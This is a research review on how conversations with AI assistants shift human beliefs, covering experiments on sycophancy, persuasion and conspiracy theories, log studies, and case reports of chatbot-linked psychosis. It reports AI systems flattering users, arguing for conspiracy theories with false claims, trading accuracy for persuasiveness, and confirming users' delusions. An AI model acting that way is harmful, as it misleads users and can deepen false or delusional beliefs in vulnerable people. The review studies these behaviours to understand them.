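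| How authentic the chatbot seemed (1 to 7) | Adopted the user's opinion | Gave both sides |
|---|---|---|
| With praise | 3.55 | 4.03 |
| Without praise | 4.09 | 3.71 |

Agreement seemed less authentic with praise than without it, and perceived authenticity predicted trust. Twenty-six people who got both praise and agreement expressed scepticism in their comments, and one compared the chatbot to a "yes man". By contrast, a man whose chatbot agreed without praising him attributed its agreement to his own "good points". People may therefore become suspicious of obvious flattery but take plain agreement as an independent opinion.

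The differences are modest, and the manipulation of praise was weak. When people rated how complimentary the chatbots seemed, the complimentary ones scored 4.97 and the neutral ones 4.81. That difference is statistically significant, but few people would notice it. The neutral chatbots were also more formal, so their tone may have mattered as much as the missing praise.

Sun and Wang found no significant overall change in attitudes to self-driving cars. But that test averages supporters and opponents together, so the changes would have cancelled out if supporters had become keener and opponents more hostile. They also report that initial attitudes held or strengthened in 68% to 73% of people with an agreeing chatbot and 57% to 60% of those with a balanced one. This analysis was exploratory, and the figures include people whose attitudes did not change. They suggest that agreement helps people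 keep their opinions, but provide little evidence on whether it makes those opinions more extreme.

### Do people prefer assistants that agree?

If people reward agreement, companies have a reason to supply it. In both experiments in their preprint, Cheng and colleagues found that people rated the agreeable replies about 9% higher in quality. They also trusted the agreeable model more and were more willing to use it again. Rathje and colleagues found that people consistently preferred agreeable chatbots to disagreeable ones and chose them when they could. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, found that such assistants immediately give people emotional support and make them feel valued.

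Conlon and Schwardmann instead found that participants slightly preferred the baseline chatbot to the more sycophantic one. On a five-point scale, they rated the sycophantic chatbot 0.07 points less useful and 0.03 points less enjoyable. They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to ask for the same chatbot again, though that difference was only weakly significant. Using GPT-5.2 instead of GPT-4o had a larger effect, raising demand for the same chatbot by more than five percentage points.

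These results are compatible because the studies made different comparisons. Rathje and Cheng offered people an assistant that took their side and one that did not. Conlon and Schwardmann compared an assistant that mostly took people's side with one that did so even more. People can like agreement without wanting more of it, and Conlon and Schwardmann think existing models may already be near the level that users like best. Their participants were also making small decisions for money. Someone who has just fallen out with her sister might want more sympathy than someone estimating a stranger's tax bill.

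Participants asked for the chatbot more often when a task was complicated or had a correct answer and less often for moral questions, so they did not seek it out for the decisions where it would polarise them most. People who used AI at least weekly moved away from their leanings more than the others did, the opposite of what one would expect if regular use made people gullible.

To see whether models were becoming more agreeable, Conlon and Schwardmann sent the 60 standard opening messages from their experiment, one for each leaning in each task, to 54 other models from eight companies. Every model gave more supporting than opposing arguments. About two thirds were less sycophantic than the baseline chatbot, and all were less sycophantic than the version with the extra instruction. Sycophancy had not risen or fallen significantly since 2024. These results are reassuring about how models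 argue when replying to a first message on an economic decision. They don't cover long conversations or approval of how someone treated a friend, where Cheng and colleagues found the largest gaps between models and people.

### Why the results differ

The studies differ in several ways at once, so it is not possible to read off the cause of the disagreement by comparing them.

| | Rathje and colleagues | Cheng and colleagues, live chat | Conlon and Schwardmann |
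|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison | A chat about pets | A less agreeable assistant | No chat |
| Assistant | Default, and instructed to agree or disagree | Instructed, but approving about as often as commercial models | Close to default, and instructed to agree more |
| What they measured | Stated attitudes | Judgments of oneself and intentions | Choices, mostly with money at stake |
| Subject | Politics | The person's own conflict | Economic decisions |
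| Result | Instructed agreement hardened opinions; standard models had no effect | People were surer of themselves after agreement than after criticism | Near-default advice moved people away from their leanings; extra agreement cancelled this |

The importance of the comparison group is the easiest to demonstrate, because it shows up within a single experiment. Suppose Conlon and Schwardmann had left out the no-chat control and compared only their two chatbots. They would have found that extra sycophancy pushed choices apart by:

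−0.033 − (−0.216) = 0.183 standard deviations

Without the control group, they could truthfully have reported that sycophancy polarises choices, but the full data show that neither chatbot polarised them. Cheng and colleagues' result comes from a comparison without such a control group. It shows that an assistant that affirms people leaves them surer of themselves than one that doesn't. This helps a developer choose between the two, but it doesn't tell a user whether she would have been better off not asking.

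The comparison group cannot explain everything, since Rathje and colleagues had a control group and still found hardening. The degree of one-sidedness probably matters too. Conlon and Schwardmann randomly assigned two levels of sycophancy, so the difference between them is good evidence that one-sidedness has an effect. Raising the share of supporting arguments from 62.0% to 77.3% changed the effect by 0.183, or about 0.012 per percentage point. If the relationship stayed linear, the effect would reach zero at about 80%, and an assistant that gave only supporting arguments would push choices apart by roughly 0.2 standard deviations. Nobody tested such an assistant on these tasks, but a chatbot told to validate someone's politics with one-sided facts comes close to it, so the two studies may have measured the same relationship at different levels of one-sidedness.

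The results from less heavily instructed models also fit this. Standard models had no effect on political attitudes, and the near-default chatbot in the economic tasks made people's choices more similar. The default assistant in the number puzzle is an exception because it slightly raised people's confidence, but people doing that puzzle might never see an example that contradicted their guess.

One study measured attitudes and another measured paid choices, but we can only guess whether that difference matters. Money might make people look for the best answer instead of the most comfortable one, but none of the experiments varied payment while keeping the rest the same. Six of the thirty economic tasks paid nothing for the answer. One of these, the question about coffee, was the only task of the thirty in which the chatbot pushed choices apart with even weak statistical significance, but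 chance alone would produce about one such result in thirty tasks.

It is equally uncertain whether personal subjects make people more susceptible. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that sycophancy may do more harm when someone's identity or self-image is involved. They found no significant difference between moral tasks and others, but sharing $3 with a stranger does not involve a person's self-image in the way a quarrel with her sister does. An assistant also has less to contribute to a quarrel, because its only information about the sister comes from the user, whereas it can give her new facts about a subject like tax brackets.

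The results of Cheng and colleagues do not directly support this idea. Agreement affected people's sense of being right about twice as much when they imagined someone else's conflict as when they discussed their own. This comparison is inconclusive because the designs differed in other ways, with people in the live chat each bringing a different conflict and talking for eight rounds. But people may also be harder to sway about a quarrel they took part in, because they remember details that aren't in the replies.

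All of these chats were in text, which leaves room for counterarguments. Suppose 38% of an assistant's arguments oppose the user, and it draws each argument independently. If it gives five arguments, there is a 91% chance that at least one opposes the user, but if a short spoken reply has room for only one, the chance is 38%. The cook who asks aloud about her potatoes might then hear that peeling helps and never hear about the bitter taste, even though the assistant is no more biased than it would be in text.

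## Can talking with an AI move beliefs towards the truth?

An assistant that argues for its own position instead of the user's might correct a false belief or spread one. Most of the evidence comes from typed chats, but one large experiment had people speak instead.

### Ten minutes of talk about feminism

In *The AI's Poker Face*, Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026) asked 616 people in the United Kingdom whether feminism had gone too far, on a scale from 0 ("not far enough") to 10 ("too far"). Some then talked aloud with GPT-4o for about ten minutes, and either could interrupt. In some conversations, the researchers told the model to maintain that feminism had not gone far enough, and in others that it had gone too far. In the rest, they gave it no position. They never told it to persuade anyone. A control group instead recorded a short statement of their own views. Everyone then answered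 the question again.

| Position the researchers gave the model | Shift compared with the control group (points) |
|---|---|
| Feminism has not gone far enough | −0.96 |
| Feminism has gone too far | +0.38 |
| None | −0.37 |

All three shifts are statistically significant. The model moved people two and a half times as far when it argued that feminism had not gone far enough as when it argued the opposite. When it had no position to argue, it still moved them towards "not far enough".

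The "not far enough" model had its largest effect on people who disagreed with it, so these conversations did not simply confirm what people already thought. For each point closer to "too far" that someone's view started, the model moved it about a quarter of a point more.

Frantzi and colleagues suspect that GPT-4o acquired a leaning in training and argues better when its instructions match that leaning. If so, an assistant can influence people without anyone intending it to. But the researchers acknowledge that widely accepted arguments may be scarcer on one side, and that people may feel some pressure to sound supportive of feminism. The control group also spent much less time on the subject, so some of the shift in the conversations without a position could come from thinking about it longer.

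The researchers also separated what the model argued from how it managed the conversation. They had a different model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, label 452 transcripts, after checking its labels against human ones on a small sample. GPT-4o praised people's insights in nearly every conversation, whatever its position. But when it argued that feminism had not gone far enough, it brought in new evidence 98% of the time and addressed people's own reasons 85% of the time. When it argued the opposite, it addressed their reasons only 52% of the time, and only 24.5% of the time with people who disagreed. It also hedged and changed the subject more often. People nevertheless found the model about equally persuasive in all three versions, which is what "poker face" in the paper's title refers to.

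Gemini labelled 87% of the conversations with an assigned position and 98% of those without one as sycophantic. In sycophantic conversations, people felt better, thought the model agreed with them more and found it more persuasive, but their opinions did not move detectably further. Similarly, Rathje and colleagues found that validation made political chats enjoyable, while one-sided facts moved opinions.

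The evidence that sycophancy made no difference is weak, though. Only about 40 conversations were free of it, and the estimate is compatible with an effect of about half a point in either direction, which is larger than the effect of the "too far" instructions. The sycophancy label also covered conversations in which the model disagreed so gently that it left the person's view unchallenged, which differs from supplying one-sided facts.

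### What the spoken studies leave out

Frantzi and colleagues' experiment shows that a spoken conversation can move opinions, but it had no text condition, so it can't show whether speech moves them more than text would. People rate a single spoken answer as slightly more credible than a written one, but this experiment doesn't establish that the same is true of a ten-minute argument.

The other evidence on spoken conversation is a 24-person test in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*. It does not settle the question either, because the researchers recruited some of the groups at different times and advise caution in comparing them.

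That study is more useful for what it shows about individuals. The researchers asked people how much they agreed with the disputed statement after each of the AI's messages, then sorted 84 of them into two groups by how their answers changed. One group of 44 ended up only about 4 points out of 100 closer to the AI's side. The other 40 moved about 44 points, mostly early on, and then drifted part of the way back. The sorting method would have divided any sample into groups, so the boundary is somewhat arbitrary. Still, an average shift of 20 points could describe hardly any of the participants.

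The question of whether feminism has gone too far has no agreed correct answer, and most of the statements in the smaller study were also matters of opinion. To find out whether conversation brings people closer to the truth, researchers need to study beliefs they can check.

### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand reported in Science in 2024 that conversations with an AI reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories. The effects were large, at 0.79 and 1.15 standard deviations. In *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, since published in Science, Phelan writes that problems with the paper's public dataset made some of the reported values hard to reproduce, and that the researchers found inconsistencies in how the paper and their analysis applied the screening criteria. These problems make new data more valuable,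 though they don't show that the effect is absent.

*Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) reports two experiments with 2,193 US adults. Each person described a conspiracy theory they found convincing and explained why. A language model condensed this into one statement, which the person rated from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). Those who rated it at least 50 then chatted with an AI that argued against it, and rated it again afterwards.

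In the second experiment, which used GPT-5.2, average belief fell from 80.5 to 65.9. In a control group that chatted about an unrelated topic, such as cats and dogs, it fell by 1.4 points. Of the people who started above 50, 23.1% ended below it, compared with 1.5% in the control group. So the conversations weakened many beliefs, but most people still thought their theory was more likely true than false.

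The first experiment tested why this works, by changing one feature of the conversation at a time.

| Version of the conversation | Average fall in belief (points) |
|---|---|
| Standard | 10.9 |
| AI told to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
| AI told to keep its replies short | 13.8 |
| People warned that the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| Presented as a debate | 11.9 |
| AI told to persuade without facts or reasoned arguments | 3.8 |

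Only the version without facts was clearly worse than the standard one. The others may still have differed moderately, because the groups were so small that the researchers could reliably detect only gaps of at least 6 or 7 points, more than half of the standard version's effect. But the result suggests that people changed their minds mainly because of the evidence they read.

Trust in AI played a smaller part. People who trusted it more moved further, but the effect was still 10.7 points for those whose trust was one standard deviation below average. The turn-by-turn study cites Boissin and colleagues, who found that such dialogues also reduce conspiracy beliefs when people think the AI is a human. The machine heuristic, the assumption that machines are objective, therefore can't be the main explanation.

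Costello and colleagues tested only text, but two of their results suggest that a voice assistant might not need to speak for long to correct a belief, provided it says the right things. The short replies worked at least as well as the longer ones with about half as many words, 588 per conversation instead of 1,226. Speaking 588 words takes about four minutes at an ordinary pace. In the second experiment, a single tailored message had an estimated 79% of the effect of the full dialogue.

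The same team produced the 2024 paper and all this newer evidence, using nearly the same procedure. The new experiments show that the effect doesn't depend on the disputed analysis, but they are not an independent replication.

### The same method in reverse

If people respond to facts, they might also respond to claims that merely sound like facts. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested this with 3,996 Americans. Each person named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then chatted with a model that had been told to argue for or against it. In most of the experiments, the researchers allowed the model to lie. Their automated fact-check classed 91% of the theories as false and 2% as true, so arguing against a theory nearly always meant arguing for the truth.

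| Model | Change in belief when it argued against the theory | Change when it argued for the theory | False claims when it argued for the theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | −12.1 | +13.6 | 26.5% |
| GPT-4o, as released | −12.9 | +11.9 | 22.8% |
| GPT-4o, told to use only accurate claims | −11.0 | +4.6 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −17.1 | +23.2 | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | −25.3 | +16.1 | 88.6% |
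| Grok 4 | −18.5 | +20.9 | 82.1% |

GPT-4o as released was about as effective at raising belief in the theories as at lowering it. In the first experiment, people rated the arguments for a theory as slightly stronger than the arguments against it (4.11 compared with 3.84 out of 5), and said they learned more new information from the arguments for it.

A little arithmetic shows how little people's own judgment protected them. Suppose an assistant argues against false theories in a share *q* of its conversations and for them in the rest. On the figures for GPT-4o as released, the average movement towards the truth is:

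12.9*q* − 11.9(1 − *q*)

This is zero when *q* is about 0.48. People's final beliefs depended almost entirely on which side the assistant took. If people could tell good arguments from bad ones, they would have ended up closer to the truth even when the assistant argued for it much less than half the time.

Instructing GPT-4o to use only accurate claims lowers the break-even point to about 0.29, which gives the truth a real advantage. This is partly because GPT-4o stopped promoting the theory in about 15% of the conversations where it was assigned to do so, and often ended up arguing against it. Even when it did promote the theory, it had only 64% of the effect of the ordinary version.

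But the model still raised belief, mostly with true statements. In the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims in each of Costello and colleagues' three GPT-4o experiments, arguing for a theory raised belief by 5 to 12 points. The model could emphasise suggestive facts and leave out the context that would explain them. The simulated assistant that reported only true observations about vaccines misled its users in much the same way.

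GPT-5.2, which is not in the table, mostly refused to promote the theories. It argued against them in 62.5% of the conversations where it was supposed to argue for them, and belief fell by an average of 14.0 points. A developer can therefore build a capable model that resists this kind of misuse, although the three other companies' models in the experiment usually complied.

Two other findings are reassuring. In the first experiment, after a second chat immediately corrected the false claims, people were 5.8 points less convinced of their theory than before the experiment, though people misled by their own assistant will not usually get a correction so quickly. Arguments against a theory also moved 16% of people by at least 40 points, compared with 7% for arguments in favour.

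People were also more careful about what they would say in public. After the AI argued against a theory, the proportion of people willing to share a post supporting it fell by 23.9 percentage points. After Claude or Grok argued for a theory, that proportion rose by less than 9 points, and neither rise was statistically significant. The posts were mock posts, but the results suggest that a false belief acquired in a private chat doesn't automatically spread.

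### More facts, fewer of them true

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) examined what makes a model persuasive and what happens to its accuracy, whereas the conspiracy experiments compared true and false conclusions. Its three experiments involved 76,977 UK adults, 19 language models and 707 political positions. The researchers told each model to persuade people of a given position, then compared those people's opinions with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

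The most effective instruction was to provide facts and evidence. It moved opinions by 10.6 percentage points, compared with 8.3 when the researchers told the model only to be as persuasive as it could. Telling the model to appeal to people's moral values was less effective than that basic instruction. Each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Personalisation added less than half a point.

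The researchers then had a model with web search check 466,769 claims. It rated 81% of them as accurate, and its scores agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers. But accuracy often dropped when persuasion improved. When told to use facts and evidence, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation, of which 62% were accurate. With other instructions, it made fewer than 10, of which 78% were accurate. Using a reward model to select their most persuasive replies also made smaller open models slightly less accurate.

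Hackenburg and colleagues estimated what would happen if someone combined the most persuasive settings. Such an AI would make 22.1 claims per conversation, 29.7% of them inaccurate, compared with averages of 5.6 and 16.0%. So the number of inaccurate claims per conversation would be:

average settings: 5.6 × 0.160 ≈ 0.9

most persuasive settings: 22.1 × 0.297 ≈ 6.6

A listener would hear about seven times as many false claims as in an average conversation, and about three times as many true ones.

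The false claims do not seem to be what persuades people. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it became less accurate but not significantly more persuasive. Rand, who also worked on this study, offers an explanation in Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*. A bot that needs many facts will "run out of good ones" and use worse ones. The trade-off between accuracy and persuasiveness isn't inevitable, since training some models on successful conversations made them more accurate without making them less persuasive.

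A month later, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's immediate effect remained, so someone who had moved 10 points would still be about 4 points from where she started.

Conversation was also 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word written message, which means the message had 66% to 71% of the conversation's effect. This is consistent with the conspiracy experiments. A single message did nearly as well as a dialogue in those experiments, but Costello and colleagues estimated that it kept anywhere from 58% to 101% of the dialogue's effect.

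Science News also describes a related study of voters. In that study, talking with a bot for about six minutes moved supporters of Kamala Harris almost four points towards Donald Trump, and Trump supporters about 2.3 points towards Harris. A bot that supported someone's existing preference had little effect. The bots rarely changed how people planned to vote.

### Could a person do as well?

The turn-by-turn study cites two earlier studies in which language models persuaded people better than humans did. Hackenburg and colleagues think AI could surpass even elite human persuaders because it can produce large amounts of information almost instantly. Costello and colleagues suggest in *Just the Facts* that humans might debunk about as well as AI if they could supply comparable evidence.

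These views are compatible. If an assistant's advantage is having relevant facts ready, a toxicologist might match it on green potatoes but not also on the moon landing, vaccines and tax policy. The same advantage would help an assistant defend a false claim on any of those subjects, and few listeners would know enough to object.

### When following the facts goes wrong

People who gave up a conspiracy theory after reading good evidence against it were reasoning well. But a claim from an assistant supports a conclusion only if the claim is true and the assistant would have been less likely to present it if the conclusion were false. If a model can produce twenty claims for either side of an argument, the number of claims it produces has a likelihood ratio of 1 and is not evidence for either side. Yet people changed their beliefs more when they heard more claims.

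The accuracy of the claims is more informative. When GPT-4o as released argued for a conspiracy theory, 22.8% of its claims were false, compared with 4.5% when it argued against one. Suppose someone checks one claim at random and finds that it is false. The likelihood ratio in favour of the assistant being on the side of the theory is:

0.228/0.045 ≈ 5

If the claim passes the check, the ratio is 0.772/0.955, or about 0.8, so she learns very little. When GPT-4o had instructions to be accurate, even a false claim gave a ratio of only 0.059/0.040, or about 1.5. In that case, checking individual claims would hardly help her, because a misleading case built from true statements contains almost as few errors as an honest one.

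## What has been observed in everyday use?

Experiments show that an AI can shift people's beliefs within minutes. But in most of them the researchers picked the topic or told the assistant which side to take, so the results don't show how often this happens when people use an assistant for their own reasons. Conversation logs, longer trials, medical case reports and interviews are closer to ordinary use, but all of them would probably miss brief uses, such as a cook asking one question about her potatoes.

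### A million and a half conversations with Claude

The largest study of logs is *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026; Mrinank Sharma, not the Sharma of the search experiments). When the paper appeared in January 2026, two of its four authors worked at Anthropic, which makes the assistant Claude. The researchers analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. To protect privacy, they had language models read the conversations. A small model filtered out those that were purely technical or in which the user had malicious aims, and a larger one, Claude Opus 4.5, rated the rest.

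One rating, "reality distortion potential", measured how far a conversation could lead the user to false beliefs. The rates in this table come from a summary of the study by Anthropic.

| Level | What the assistant does | Share of conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Mild | Flatters the user, or leaves a minor factual error uncorrected | About 1 in 60 |
| Moderate | Validates a questionable belief, leaves a misperception unchallenged, or gives biased information | About 1 in 245 |
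| Severe | Confirms a delusional belief, or gives fabricated information | About 1 in 1,300 |

The "severe" rating covers more than delusions. In Anthropic's example, someone with ordinary symptoms worries about having a rare disease. If Claude confirms the self-diagnosis without caveats, the conversation is rated "severe". If it explains that many conditions share those symptoms and suggests seeing a doctor, the rating is "none".

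These levels mostly describe what the assistant did, and the user may not have believed it. So Claude Opus 4.5 also looked for signs that the user had adopted a false belief, such as saying "you've opened my eyes" or acting on the belief. It found them in 0.048% of conversations, or about 1 in 2,100. That is about a tenth as many conversations as it rated moderate or severe.

Sharma and colleagues regard this as a lower bound, because people can be misled without saying so. That seems right for cases like the cook's. The rater may also have missed errors that it shares with the assistant. About 60% of the conversations were with Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from the same family as the rater, and if both models were wrong about solanine, the rater would have missed a wrong answer about potatoes.

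But the count of severe cases could also be too high. The model's ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but this is a loose measure on a four-level scale, since rating a moderate conversation as severe counts as agreement. Moderate conversations outnumber severe ones by about five to one, so if the model wrongly rated one in ten of them as severe, those errors would make up more than half of the severe total. Sharma and colleagues warn against treating the rates as precise.

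### How the beliefs grew

The models also grouped similar conversations and summarised each group. In conversations rated moderate or severe for distorted belief, Claude usually went wrong by agreeing with the user. The next most common problem was false precision, where Claude gave specific answers to questions nobody could answer. It seldom invented facts outright. The most common subject was what another person was thinking or feeling, and Claude had only the user's account to go on.

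In one group of severe cases, users suspected that someone was watching or persecuting them. Over 30 to 50 exchanges or more, Claude treated technical glitches and coincidences as proof, with replies such as "CONFIRMED" and "SMOKING GUN". In another group, users came to believe they had a special cosmic role. They took each reply as independent confirmation and often cited answers from other AI systems as further evidence. The simulated users who became certain of false beliefs made much the same mistake, although the real users were not neutral reasoners. Most actively asked for agreement, and few tested their beliefs against anything else.

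The logs can't show what these people would have believed without Claude. Someone who opens a conversation by asking whether her neighbours are spying on her already suspects it. Such suspicions often grew during the conversation, but they might also have grown if the person had spent the evening on a forum or alone.

### From conversations to people

A rate of 1 in 1,300 amounts to many conversations when an assistant is widely used. Sharma and colleagues imagine a chatbot that has 100 million conversations a day. At the rates they found for Claude, about 76,000 conversations a day would be severe, and users would show signs of having adopted a false belief in about 48,000. These figures are only a rough guide to the scale of the problem, because other assistants may do better or worse.

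We can't convert conversations into people without knowing how the severe ones are distributed. Suppose they happened at random, and someone had 1,000 conversations in a year. Her chance of at least one severe conversation would be:

1 − (1 − 1/1,300)^1,000 ≈ 0.54

On that assumption, more than half of heavy users would have a severe conversation every year. But these conversations are clearly not random, since Anthropic says they mostly involve people who repeatedly seek guidance on personal and emotional decisions. The 76,000 could therefore come from a much smaller group who return several times a day, while most users never have one.

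The risk also varies greatly by subject. Besides distorted beliefs, the study rated how far people handed over their value judgments and their actions to the assistant. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle were rated moderate or severe on at least one of these three measures, as were about 5% of those about health. For software development, which accounted for about 40% of all use, the rate was below 1%. An average over all conversations therefore understates the risk for people asking about relationships and overstates it for people writing software.

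### Users liked these conversations

Claude's users can give a conversation a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Sharma and colleagues applied the same ratings to more than 500,000 conversations with this feedback, from late 2024 to late 2025. Conversations rated moderate or severe got a larger share of thumbs-up than average, and this held across topics.

People who regretted sending a message that Claude had drafted gave less positive feedback than average, but people who had adopted a false belief still gave more positive feedback than average. That is as one would expect, since people who hold a false belief don't realise it is false. Thumbs-up ratings are therefore a poor way to detect this problem, as OpenAI also learned from the GPT-4o update it withdrew.

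The comparison is limited because people who leave feedback aren't typical users, and nobody knows how the same people would have rated a more candid reply. Sharma and colleagues also tested whether a reward model would encourage the kind of reply users seemed to prefer. They wrote 360 prompts designed to invite such replies, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer each one 32 times, and used one of Anthropic's reward models to pick the best answer. Choosing answers this way barely raised or lowered the rate of bad ones, so that reward model did little to reinforce or correct for the users' apparent preference.

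In the feedback data, conversations rated moderate or severe became more common over the year, with a sharp rise around June 2025. Anthropic says that its models have meanwhile become less sycophantic. Both could be true if people were bringing more personal problems to Claude, or if satisfied programmers had stopped leaving feedback. The researchers could not tell which explanation was right.

### What OpenAI has counted

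In October 2025 OpenAI described how it had changed ChatGPT's responses to people in distress and estimated how many people were affected. Raicu, who directs the Internet Ethics programme at the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics, quotes its estimate that about 0.07% of users active in a given week, and 0.01% of messages, show possible signs of psychosis or mania. The Decoder calculates that 0.07% of 800 million weekly users is about 560,000 people. OpenAI also estimated that 0.15% of weekly users, or 1.2 million people, show signs of emotional dependence on the chatbot. It calls these figures rough and says the categories overlap.

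OpenAI's 0.07% and Anthropic's 0.076% measure different things. Anthropic counted conversations in which the assistant distorted, or could have distorted, what someone believed, while OpenAI counted people who seemed unwell, whatever ChatGPT had said to them. ChatGPT has too many such users for OpenAI to treat them as a rare exception, but this doesn't mean that ChatGPT made any of them ill, because any group of 800 million people will include many with psychosis.

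### Four weeks of text or voice

A randomised trial can separate the effect of an assistant from the kind of person who uses it, which logs can't do. The best-known long trial is reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a collaboration between MIT and OpenAI. This is the trial in which people opened up more to text chatbots than to voice ones. For four weeks, 981 people used a chatbot by text, with a neutral voice or with an engaging voice. The researchers also assigned them to discuss personal topics, non-personal topics or whatever they liked.

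The trial measured loneliness, contact with real people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use. It did not measure whether anyone's beliefs became more or less accurate. A companion report, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), lists the questionnaires. For example, people rated their loneliness from 1 to 4 and their emotional dependence from 1 to 5.

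The first version of the paper, in March 2025, drew wide press coverage. It reported that people were on average less lonely afterwards, especially if they had used the engaging voice, and that long daily use could make matters worse. The later version, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, is more cautious and reports no significant effect of text or voice, or of the type of conversation, on any of the four outcomes. So the trial provides no good evidence that talking to a chatbot, rather than typing, makes people more or less lonely or dependent.

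People who chose to use the chatbot more had consistently worse outcomes, whichever version they had. But the researchers didn't assign the amount of use, and people who were already struggling may have turned to the chatbot more often. Most people also used it very little. The average was about five minutes a day, far shorter than the long sessions in the most worrying logs.

The trial had no group without a chatbot, so even the fall in loneliness in the first version could have had other causes. Studies that had one found little benefit. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) reports no significant overall effect on loneliness, social health or relationships. UBC Psychology's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* describes a two-week study of 296 new university students. Texting another student eased loneliness, but a supportive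 chatbot helped no more than writing one sentence a day in a journal.

These findings bear on belief only indirectly. In the trial, people who trusted the chatbot more and felt more drawn to it were also more dependent on it. In Anthropic's logs, conversations that risked misleading or disempowering the user more often showed signs of having done so when the user was strongly attached to Claude or treated it as an authority. Dependence may make people easier to mislead, but both results are correlations. A trial like this one could test the idea fairly easily by adding a quiz on the subjects people had discussed.

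### Delusions and long chats

Doctors have begun to publish cases of psychosis in which a chatbot seems to have played a part. Some call this "AI psychosis", although it is not an established diagnosis. The doctors disagree on whether the chatbot caused the illness, made it worse or was simply there while it developed, and the cases support different answers.

*Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a 13-year-old girl who came to hospital with delusions of grandeur and voices in her head. Her parents found thousands of messages to a chatbot, beginning three months earlier. It had told her, falsely, that someone she liked returned her feelings, and when she asked about past lives, its replies suggested that she had supernatural powers. The messages came first and their content matches the delusions, so this looks like the best case for causation. But she also had a mild fever after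 a week of cold symptoms, total insomnia and fluctuating confusion, and her doctors looked extensively for a physical cause.

In another case the illness clearly came before the chatbot use. In *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure*, Palaniyappan and Krishnadas (2026) describe a 19-year-old man who believed that online media were sending him coded messages about a mission. Doctors diagnosed psychosis and prescribed medication. Six weeks later he had improved little and was spending most evenings alone with a chatbot, which may have interfered with his recovery.

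*Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a third patient, a man in his thirties who had a manic episode brought on by drugs. It reports that the chatbot appeared to reinforce his delusions and contradict medical advice. Contradicting medical advice is bad for a patient in that state, whatever made him ill. The report includes excerpts from the chats, so readers don't have to rely on the patient's memory.

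One reason for scepticism is that people with psychosis have built the technology of the day into their delusions for over a century, as *Psychosis in the Age of Large Language Models (LLMs)* points out. On this view, a patient who would once have heard messages in the radio now finds them in a chatbot. Unlike a radio, however, a chatbot can agree with a delusion, ask about it and add details, which is why the same review suggests that chatbots may become part of delusions more easily than earlier technologies did.

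Most proposed explanations fall between the two extremes. *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis* (Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues, 2026) suggests that sycophancy and invented facts act on people who are already vulnerable. *Chatbot relational dependence and psychosis risk* (Treuer and Incze, 2026) compares heavy use to a behavioural addiction, which could interact with a tendency to psychosis much as a drug might, but without intoxication. Both proposals still need testing.

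More cases of the same kind won't show whether chatbots cause harm. About half of US adults use chatbots, so even if chatbots were harmless, roughly half of newly ill patients would probably have used one. Researchers would need to compare how patients and similar healthy people had used chatbots before the patients' first symptoms appeared. Counts of published cases can also include entries that aren't cases. *Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk*, which proposes a "delusional feedback loop", has a numbered table of cases, but number 21 is an expert commentary about no particular patient and number 22 is a review of other research.

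### Do people check?

Most users are not in crisis, and for them the important question is whether they look beyond the first answer. In 2024, Wardle, Urbani and Wang watched 27 people search for health information with Google, ChatGPT and Alexa while thinking aloud (*Evolving Health Information–Seeking Behavior in the Context of Google AI Overviews*, 2025). Everyone looked up whether the herb St John's wort helps with depression, which the researchers chose because the science is unsettled. Each participant also researched a question of their own, such as what to do about a jellyfish sting. One wanted to fact-check a supposed link between plane crashes and diversity programmes.

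These people used AI alongside other sources rather than simply accepting its answers, and they chose their tools partly by how serious the problem was. They often skipped the AI summary at the top of Google's results and went to the links below. They found Alexa convenient but too limited for complicated health questions. Many used ChatGPT because it was quick and clear, even when they doubted its accuracy.

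People were probably more careful than usual, though, because a researcher sat with them and asked whether they trusted each result and why. The study also required everyone to use all three tools, so it can't show how often people consult a second source when nobody asks them to.

Surveys cover more people but rely on what people report about themselves. Wardle and colleagues cite a survey of 2,002 US adults, about a third of whom had asked a language model health questions. Of that third, 62% said they usually went to a search engine first, and 14% went to the language model first. In another survey, of 2,406 people, about a fifth had used ChatGPT for health information. Of these users, 36% had asked for a referral because of its answers, and 31% had changed their medication. A doctor can catch a mistake when someone asks for a referral, but may not be involved when someone changes their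 medication. The figures don't show how many people spoke to a doctor first.

Wardle and colleagues cite research suggesting that older people sometimes ask a voice assistant to confirm what they already know about health, but distrust the results and prefer to hear from a doctor. Asking for confirmation invites the assistant to agree with them, but their distrust protects them from being swayed if it does.

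People checked much less when researchers recorded their behaviour without prompting them to check. In the experiment by Anderl and colleagues, only about 7% of participants looked anything up. They had little reason to care about the answers, so someone with a real symptom would presumably check more often. In Anthropic's logs, users who were building on a doubtful belief rarely tested it during the conversation, but the logs can't show whether they checked elsewhere.

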